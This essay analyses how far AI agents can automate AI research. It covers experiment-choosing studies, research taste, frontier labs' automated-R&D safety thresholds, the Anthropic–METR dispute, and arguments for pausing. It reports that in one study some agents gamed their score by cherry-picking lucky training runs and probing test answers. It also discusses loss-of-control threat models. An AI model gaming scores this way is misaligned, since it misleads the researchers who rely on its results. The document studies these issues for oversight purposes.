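Under Amdahl's law, the parts of research that don't speed up limit the overall gain, and those parts depend on compute as well as human judgement. By Kwa's rule of thumb, AI has to make researchers' labour about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of R&D, because the company's compute stays fixed. An eightfold engineering speed-up could therefore produce less than a twofold gain even if engineering made up 82% of the labour. METR saw no evidence of a significant compute bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and experiments can slow research without stopping it.

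The same assumptions determine how much faster automated engineering could make Anthropic's research. If engineering is 47% of the work and already 8 times faster, making it instantaneous would raise the total speed-up only from 1.7 to about 1.9. Allowing for compute gives a similar limit of about 2, because engineering's larger share of the labour offsets labour's smaller effect on progress. If the measured gain instead reflects the 2.5-fold engineering speed-up of late 2025, engineering would be about 69% of the work, and automating it completely could make research about 3.2 times as fast. Later models will help show which case is right, as long as Anthropic also reports how much of the research direction its staff still choose.

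## How well AI systems choose experiments and research directions

When code is easy to produce but compute is scarce, choosing better experiments helps more than coding faster. How well AI systems choose experiments depends on how much people have decided beforehand. They do very well when every attempt returns a score within minutes or hours, but badly when they have to judge for themselves whether an answer is good.

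### Improving a fixed score

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a program that lets an AI agent improve the training of a small language model overnight (Karpathy, 2026). The agent can edit only one file, which contains the model's design and training code. Karpathy fixed the data, the test and the five-minute length of each run. The agent makes a change, trains the model, keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better, and tries again. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain English.

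*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, about one for every 35 attempts. Together, the improvements made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster. The agent's failures hardly mattered because each took only five minutes, though such a low success rate would suggest poor taste in a human researcher.

Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of methods companies have used for years to search automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up online. The agent does have more freedom, but it still relies on the score to judge which ideas were good. The score can be misleading, since a change that helps in the first five minutes might limit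 a model's performance over months of training.

An agent can make progress in machine learning by relying mostly on other people's ideas. OpenAI ran a competition called Parameter Golf to train the best language model within tight limits on size and compute, and the company Weco AI entered an agent. Jiang (2026), in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, reports that the agent ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days and set seven of the 47 accepted records, while the most successful human set three. Almost all the ideas behind its records came from research papers or other participants. For one record, the agent took a design change from a paper, found that it made the model too big, and devised a way to compress it. The score barely improved until another participant posted a better way to split up text for the model, and the agent combined all three changes. Jiang runs Weco, so this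 is a company's account of its own product, but he had no obvious reason to understate the agent's originality.

### Designing experiments for a given problem

AI did more of the research in Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak models supervising stronger ones. Nine Claude agents proposed methods, tested them and shared their findings, at a total cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two people.

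The comparison favors the agents less than it appears to. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the two people were tuning four methods from earlier papers. If the two worked eight hours a day for seven days, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, which let them fit their methods to the test.

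Wen and colleagues also gave the agents direction by assigning each of the nine a different broad line of research to start from. When agents chose their own starting points, they soon converged on a few approaches and improved more slowly.

Claude was also poor at judging ideas before trying them. In preliminary work, Wen and colleagues had it write many specific ideas in advance. The agents did much worse when given these ideas than when given vague directions, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. They did better when they could run a quick test and drop whatever failed. Each training run took less than two hours, so they had time to try many ideas that turned out to be wrong.

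Wen and colleagues therefore consider it debatable whether automated research needs taste or only sufficient diversity. Diversity may well be enough when experiments take little time and compute. But a company choosing what to include in a training run that takes months can't try dozens of alternatives and keep the best.

People also had to decide which results to trust. Some agents retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. Others worked out the test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and someone who looked only at the score would have mistaken them for progress.

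The genuine methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one also worked on maths and coding data, but another worked on maths and failed on code. The researchers then used Anthropic's production training system to try, on Claude Sonnet 4, a method that had earlier closed 78% of the gap. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found the right way to apply it, but a company would have to find one before the method was useful.

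In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, people chose three to five benchmarks, and five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

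The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems where the researchers had proposed any.

This doesn't show that the agents had better taste, because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea but couldn't test and revise it. Suppose each new idea, from a person or an AI, independently has a 5% chance of working well. The chance that at least one works is 19% with four ideas, which is about how many the researchers supplied per problem, and over 99.9% with 150. Chen and colleagues also don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but as evidence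 for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

They also tested whether people could help by setting the direction. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although a similar step had helped in April. One reason may be that the August agents began by reading a survey of earlier research, so they already had plenty of human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the approach of a single 2023 paper. The agents may not have needed new advice from an expert, but they still got human direction from earlier research.

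The August study also gives better evidence that such methods can work on a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to reduce all ten problems in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not change the training method. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The result covers only the ten problems in the audit, but it suggests that AI can do valuable work on a leading model when people can measure what they want.

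### Choosing the next step

Researchers often have to choose their next step without a score to guide them. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make such choices, based on real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. Various Claude models received only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the AI's or the researcher's next step was better.

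The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the human's decision had room for improvement, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

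Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how the model would do in ordinary work. If a fifth of the researchers' decisions were detours and the rest were strong, a model that beat the human on 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong decisions would win 29% of the time overall. It would win half the time only if more than two-thirds of the decisions were detours. This is only an illustration, because many real decisions are neither detours nor especially strong, but it suggests that people still chose better on the whole.

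Using an AI judge adds more doubt. The judge knew how the human's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may favour the way other Claude models write or reason. These biases would probably affect all the models, so the improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone. With 129 moments, though, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

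Even a reliable version of this test would cover only part of research judgement. A model that can identify what to check next when a run crashes has some tactical judgement, but it might still fail to detect, three days into a project, that the whole approach is wrong.

### Answering an open-ended question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole projects based on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect changes in the data going into a model for tables. The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents'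 papers as they would conference submissions.

Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model and a separate budget for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Most of the people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

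The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the writing hard to follow and the contributions slight, but they objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to the conclusions the agents drew from them. For example, the agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and made what the reviewer called "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal could work.

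The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to ones they had once considered. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining 110 hours or so on a paper about why the problem couldn't be solved. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

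AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents' own review system never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better experiment. They seemed unable to tell fatal objections from minor ones, a skill that is part of research taste.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, in case the result reflected a weakness in the first setup. The agent found a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving too little to test its best idea thoroughly.

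Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and another team might have chosen different questions. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result reflects only the AI systems available in mid-2026.

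This result still matters for an AI that executes research on questions people give it. The agents were given a question and could write and run all the code, but they couldn't produce a trustworthy answer. Doing all the engineering therefore isn't the same as doing all the research execution, at least when a question has no automatic score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development consists of such questions. If most of it is like choosing training data, where a company can compare the results of two runs, the agents' weakness would slow progress much less than the reviews of their work suggest.

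### Choosing the problem

Testing whether AI can choose a good problem is harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. TastyBench, a small benchmark from December 2025, uses citations as a substitute. It starts with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024, narrows them to 38 that proposed new algorithms for maths, coding or reasoning, and ranks these by how quickly each gained citations over its first 15 months.

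A language model summarized each paper's main idea, leaving out the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, judging which project a researcher should pursue or which would gain citations faster. A method like the one that turns wins and losses into chess ratings converted these judgments into a ranking, which was compared with the ranking by citations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective at ranking research ideas by how well they had worked, regardless of how the question was phrased. Longer descriptions of the methods didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often revealed the result, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual one.

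The researchers concluded that these models didn't have superhuman taste, but not that they were worse than people. They hadn't tested any people, and experts might also do badly at this task because citations depend on fame, timing and luck as well as the value of the idea. All the papers in the initial collection had at least 20 citations, so the models never had to distinguish a moderately good idea from one that went nowhere. That may be easier, and it is more useful to a company with limited compute.

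A much larger study, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models in four research areas with the work of whole research communities. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the literature that researchers cited, and 18% in matching their ideas. They often chose the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approach.

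A low match could mean that the models had original ideas, so experts reviewed proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely the experts thought they were to succeed. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. The experts might have undervalued unfamiliar ideas, and nobody ran the experiments to find out, but the reviews make it less likely that the models had found good directions that people had missed.

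This fits the two NeurIPS projects, where the agents began with sensible hypotheses but failed to turn them into convincing research. Zhong and colleagues likewise conclude that models are limited more by developing concrete approaches than by finding directions. These results suggest that it may be easier for a model to name a promising topic, which it can learn from the literature, than to work out which experiment would settle a question about it. People often assume the opposite, that AI will master tactical taste first and strategic taste last.

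### Whether models can learn taste

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire. It compares taste with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, which models also used to do badly. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (2026), machine learning researcher Colin Raffel describes a model doing a day or two of experimental work in 15 minutes. He has heard that models are weaker at coming up with ideas, but he also suspects this may soon change.

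The main reason for doubt is that evidence about whether an idea was good arrives rarely and late. Paleka gives the same reason for automating engineering first. An agent running Karpathy's program learns after five minutes whether a change worked. In the 15 months over which TastyBench counts citations, the agent could get about 130,000 such results, one after another. An agent can't practise choosing research programmes at anything like that rate.

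Using past research avoids the delay because the results are already known. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a method that trains one model to predict which paper in a pair will gain more citations. The method then uses that model's ratings to train a second model to propose ideas that rate highly. Other papers, including *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), describe attempts to teach models the taste of individual researchers.

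A model trained on citations would learn what researchers find interesting, which isn't quite the same as what makes AI systems better. Its training data would include few failed ideas, since researchers seldom publish them. Some of what it learned would also go out of date as models grew, which Sourbut expects to happen to human taste too. The second model might learn to get higher scores from the judge without having better ideas, much as the agents in Anthropic's April study found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

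AI systems might judge research better as reviewers, because they can then look at actual experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at recognising weak research than at producing good research. If so, companies could use its reviews as a training signal. But both papers in their study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. The AI reviewers were also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work that the human experts thought should clearly be rejected.

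Taste may therefore improve unevenly. Models should first learn to choose between small experiments that finish in an hour, where companies can produce as many examples as their compute allows. Learning which results will hold in the largest training runs should take longer, because each example requires far more compute. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with safety, where some failures appear only after an AI has been working for days. They propose training models to predict whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it, and improving AI's decisions about what to try first and when to stop. If such predictions became accurate, a company would get more from the same compute even if people still chose the research questions.

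Wen and colleagues note that their agents logged every failed method and dead end, which published papers mostly leave out. Training a later model on such logs might still not teach it to judge which experiments are worth running, because the logs contain results only for the experiments that were run, not for those passed over. A company could test a model's judgment by having the model and its researchers rank the same planned experiments, then running all of them, including those that both ranked low.

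## Which company thresholds a system that executes but does not direct would meet

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for AI that helps build better AI. Some thresholds depend on whose job AI could do, some on whether it has a particular capability, and some on how much faster AI progress has become. A system that carries out all the research on questions people give it would meet only some of these thresholds.

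| Threshold | What it tests | Verdict | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026: automate an entry-level researcher's work | A job | Met | "entry-level" |
| OpenAI, High: be as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer | A job | Met | "assistant" |
| Google DeepMind: automate the work of any team that improves AI | A job | Unclear | "any team" |
| Anthropic, current: replace all research staff | A job | Not met | "entire set" |
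| OpenAI, Critical: be a superhuman research scientist | A capability | Not met | "research-scientist" |
| OpenAI, Critical: produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Acceleration | Unclear | "sustainably" |
| Google DeepMind: make AI progress much faster than in the past | Acceleration | Unclear | "substantially" |
| Anthropic, current: double the pace of progress | Acceleration | Unclear | "research and/or engineering" |

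The current Anthropic thresholds are from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The OpenAI thresholds are from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind thresholds are from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. A later revision of the OpenAI or Google DeepMind framework could change whether a system that executes but does not direct would meet that company's thresholds.

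### Doing a researcher's job

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. According to Anthropic, new employees mostly carry out specific tasks that someone else has chosen. A system that can investigate any research question it is given could do that job, so it would meet the threshold. Anthropic would then have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

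The one Anthropic threshold that an execution-only system would clearly meet, the entry-level test, is no longer in force. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross this threshold, but added that ruling it out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the test.

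The closest test in Anthropic's current policy is much harder to pass, because its models would have to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost. If 900 of a company's 1,000 research staff carry out experiments and the other 100 decide which experiments are worth doing, an AI system that replaces the 900 would transform the company but still fail the test.

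Anthropic also scores its models on how well they could substitute for its researchers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. thezvi suspects Anthropic skipped much of the model's general training because it wanted the model only for internal work. If so, a company could build a very good research system that looks unremarkable on a general index, at least until it helps build something better.

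A model meets Google DeepMind's threshold if it can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers who work on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. If "any" means every team, an execution-only system fails, because some teams decide what to study. If one team is enough, the system might qualify by replacing a group whose managers give it well-defined problems, such as making training code run faster. Google's cost limit is also stricter than Anthropic's, which would allow a system that cost four times as much as the people it replaced.

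OpenAI's High threshold requires less autonomy than either. A model meets this threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. An assistant works on problems that someone else chooses, so this almost describes an execution-only system. OpenAI calls for stronger security at this level, but not a halt.

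### OpenAI's research intern and its planned researcher

OpenAI's Critical threshold is for AI that can improve itself recursively, which the company equates with fully automated AI R&D. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned in the 2023 version of its framework that a self-improving system could produce a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to anticipate or react to.

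A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. The first is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent". An execution-only system doesn't qualify, because a research scientist has to find good problems as well as work on them. The second is to speed up OpenAI's progress until a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

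The definition is slightly inconsistent, since a company could reach the level for "fully automated" research by becoming five times faster while people still chose every research question. An execution-only system might not speed up research that much, though. In the earlier illustration, ten times the research labour with no extra compute made progress between 1.8 and 4.3 times faster. The AI Futures Project's estimates for unlimited coding labour are much higher, so a fivefold acceleration remains possible.

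The distinction matters because, under the 2025 text, OpenAI has to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. No other company threshold in the table has a halt written directly into it.

OpenAI also has public goals for automated research. In September 2026 it wrote in *Research acceleration* that it had reached one of them, an "automated research intern". By its definition, the intern does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements.

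The intern does the same kind of work as an execution-only system but on shorter tasks. If a project needs 20 tasks of three days each, the intern can do all 20, but somebody still has to divide the project into those tasks and notice if the tenth result makes the rest pointless. An execution-only system would take the whole project and return an answer. The intern's tasks are also "well-defined", which excludes much of what went wrong when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions. Those agents struggled mainly with choosing convincing tests and knowing when to start again.

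OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying this system should be able to "further progress on deep learning and alignment". That description leaves open who would choose the problems. The "researcher" could be an execution-only system that works for months instead of days while people still choose the problems. If the AI chose them better than the best people could, it would also meet the Critical threshold.

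These goals are product milestones, so OpenAI doesn't have to add safeguards when it reaches one. But if OpenAI says its AI can do a few days of research unaided, outsiders have reason to ask whether that AI has reached the High threshold, at which OpenAI does have to add them.

### The dispute over Anthropic's February Risk Report

Anthropic and METR disagreed in early 2026 about how much follows from showing that AI can't fully automate research. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating R&D. As METR describes it, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not at or very close to the point of fully automating R&D, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being.

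Anthropic's models had done so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

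Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure was still one-sided because Anthropic asked only the people who gave worrying answers to reconsider. This can make the model look less capable, but it can't show whether anyone else underestimated the model.

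One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the threshold unlikely and one hadn't said.

Anthropic would have learned little even from 15 clear answers, because the lowest option was a probability below 50%. Someone who saw a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was impossible. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

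The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Staff read in the title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The table with the main question covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also had doubts because software developers in its earlier experiments had misjudged how AI affected their own work. The sample of 16 people was also small. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say no, as many as 18% of the whole staff could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level.

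METR's broader objection was that automating research execution alone could already make progress dangerously fast. It therefore marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that ruling out full automation was enough to treat the risk as low.

The objection applies more to Anthropic's stated argument than to its survey question. A system that only executes could replace an entry-level researcher, so a well-run survey should have detected it. But a system could speed everyone up a great deal without being able to replace any single employee, and neither the argument nor the survey would have revealed that.

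METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, figures on its internal use and capability scores. METR found these helpful but not sufficient, and also wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before it automated fields such as weapons development.

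Anthropic gave part of its answer during the review. METR sent it a list of disagreements in March, and by late April expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey. METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one that assumed the correction. In the second, it dropped the complaint about the missing answer but kept its objection about acceleration. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but let both versions appear without redactions.

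Anthropic gave a fuller answer on acceleration in its August risk report. Zinner quotes it as saying that leading indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2", and that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't yet crossed its threshold. By then the argument had moved from whether ruling out full automation was enough to whether the pace had doubled.

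### Doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic has changed its acceleration test several times since February. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress, which is harder to double because experiments also need compute.

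The July version has three conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the normal rate. Automation of "research and/or engineering" must plausibly account for much of the increase, rather than more staff or compute. And the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Because this threshold is worded with "and/or", Anthropic can meet it without AI choosing any research questions. A system that only executes therefore qualifies if it speeds up progress enough.

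To meet Anthropic's threshold, its models must improve at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. For example, if a company's models normally gain 12 points a year on some index but once gained 16 a year across three generations, they would have to gain 32 points a year rather than 24. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did in one particular earlier period, which doesn't by itself show that the company met the threshold.

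Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace means. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, together they give a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a company that achieves this in one year has doubled its pace.

To double the overall pace of progress, an execution-only system would have to more than double the pace of algorithmic progress, because it can improve algorithms but can't build data centres any faster. If compute still only triples in a year, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would give a 27-fold total gain, which is only one and a half times the normal overall pace. The verdict is "unclear" mainly because, in the earlier illustration of ten times the research labour, progress became three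 times faster only when labour could replace compute fairly easily.

The system could also fail the condition about further acceleration. Suppose it takes over all research execution in January and the pace of progress rises to 2.2 times normal, but then stays there because people already spend all their time choosing questions. Although the pace has more than doubled, Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold met because progress wouldn't accelerate further.

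In July, Anthropic also ruled out a less obvious case, in which ideas become so much harder to find that progress would halve without AI, and AI exactly makes up for this. The company would be moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold because the two effects might go on cancelling out, and it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That makes sense for a warning about runaway progress, but it means AI could take over nearly all research execution at a company without the threshold being crossed. The test would therefore be a poor choice for someone worried about people losing control of the work.

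Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is simpler but vaguer. A model meets it if its use makes AI progress accelerate "substantially" from past rates. Like Anthropic's, it doesn't depend on who chooses the research questions, so a system that executes but does not direct could meet it, depending on how much faster progress becomes and what Google considers substantial.

### Anthropic's decision that it had met the threshold

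Anthropic has already applied its acceleration test to AI that does less than an execution-only system would. The decision appeared in documents for its stock market listing. Zinner reports that on 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models.

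In August, AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D but was not yet fully autonomous, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If that level of involvement, together with the expected improvements, was enough to meet a company's threshold, then a system that performed all research execution would probably meet it too.

Some people outside the company read the evidence the same way. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that, judging by METR's report and the policy's text, the threshold "has already been crossed". But Anthropic's decision rests partly on forecasts that outsiders can't check. The company redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment and didn't say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

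A forecast-based test can flag an acceleration earlier than benchmark scores, which show it only after the research that caused it is over. But it also gives the company a lot of discretion. thezvi expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed it. He would prefer them to honour the threshold as written, because agreeing on one in advance is meant to limit how much a company can talk itself out of later.

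### What a company has to do after crossing

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's commitment when it meets the threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic doesn't have to pause. It says in the policy that it will take on ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, test its models systematically for dangerous goals, and publish what it finds.

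Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic has to catch up with their precautions. Neither situation applies if Anthropic is in a close race with less careful rivals. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

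Anthropic could have crossed the automated R&D threshold as a company without having any model that triggers an outside review. It must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. But its November decision rested partly on forecasts, and it didn't consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

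Anthropic has since adopted a rule that avoids this problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. The rule depends on what a company uses the model for, so it would cover an execution-only system without anyone having to decide whether that system had automated research.

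UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its frontier models. In the current version, Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Automating all research execution would be a natural candidate for one of these.

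### Laws and official codes

Governments have named automated AI research as a concern without saying when AI has achieved it. Transformer notes that the EU AI Act and the White House's 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI treat AI that develops AI as a key concern. The Act's introductory part mentions models that train other models as one possible source of large-scale risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for such risks, but it doesn't specify how much of the research AI has to do, or whether it counts if people choose the questions.

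California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk by the deaths or damage a model could contribute to and by a few ways this could happen. These include a model evading its developer's control, but not automating research.

Anthropic's own proposal for a law (Anthropic, June 2026) doesn't contain a definition either. Anthropic recommended covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI R&D. It suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Under a rule like this, a company has the same duties whether people or AI systems run its experiments.

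## Arguments for and against pausing when engineering is automated

A pause rule that counts automated engineering as automated research is more likely to trigger too early. Companies would then stop work that would have been safe, and the careful ones may lose their lead to rivals who carry on. Waiting until AI can choose the research makes it more likely that the pause comes too late, when AI may already be improving faster than people can understand or control.

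### Weighing the two errors

Suppose there is a probability p that automated engineering will soon lead to progress people can't control. Let L be the harm from failing to pause in that case, and C the cost of a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. Pausing has the lower expected cost if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

p > C / (C + L)

If missing a real warning would do 19 times as much harm as pausing needlessly, pausing makes sense once the probability that the warning is real exceeds 5%. If the two would be equally harmful, the probability has to exceed 50%. This calculation assumes that a pause would work, and it leaves out the option of waiting a few months for better evidence.

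thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many disagreements about the need to slow down come from different expectations of how fast AI will advance by default. Better evidence may not settle these disagreements. At a July 2025 workshop that CSET held for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, people with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. Each group could explain away evidence against its view. If AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected fast progress could blame the software around the model. If AI took over more research tasks, those who expected slow progress could say those tasks were the easy ones.

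CSET describes four ways the automation of research could go. In an explosion, AI takes over more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next. In a fizzle, AI also takes over more of the work, but further improvements become too hard to find and progress levels off. Under Amdahl's law, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but the work it can't do limits progress to a manageable pace. In an "expanding pie", people keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

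A pause when AI takes over engineering would be well timed in an explosion and unnecessary in a fizzle or under Amdahl's law. In an expanding pie, it would make sense as a way to limit speed, but less so as a way to keep people involved. All four scenarios could look much the same while AI is taking over the engineering, which is why CSET thinks an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

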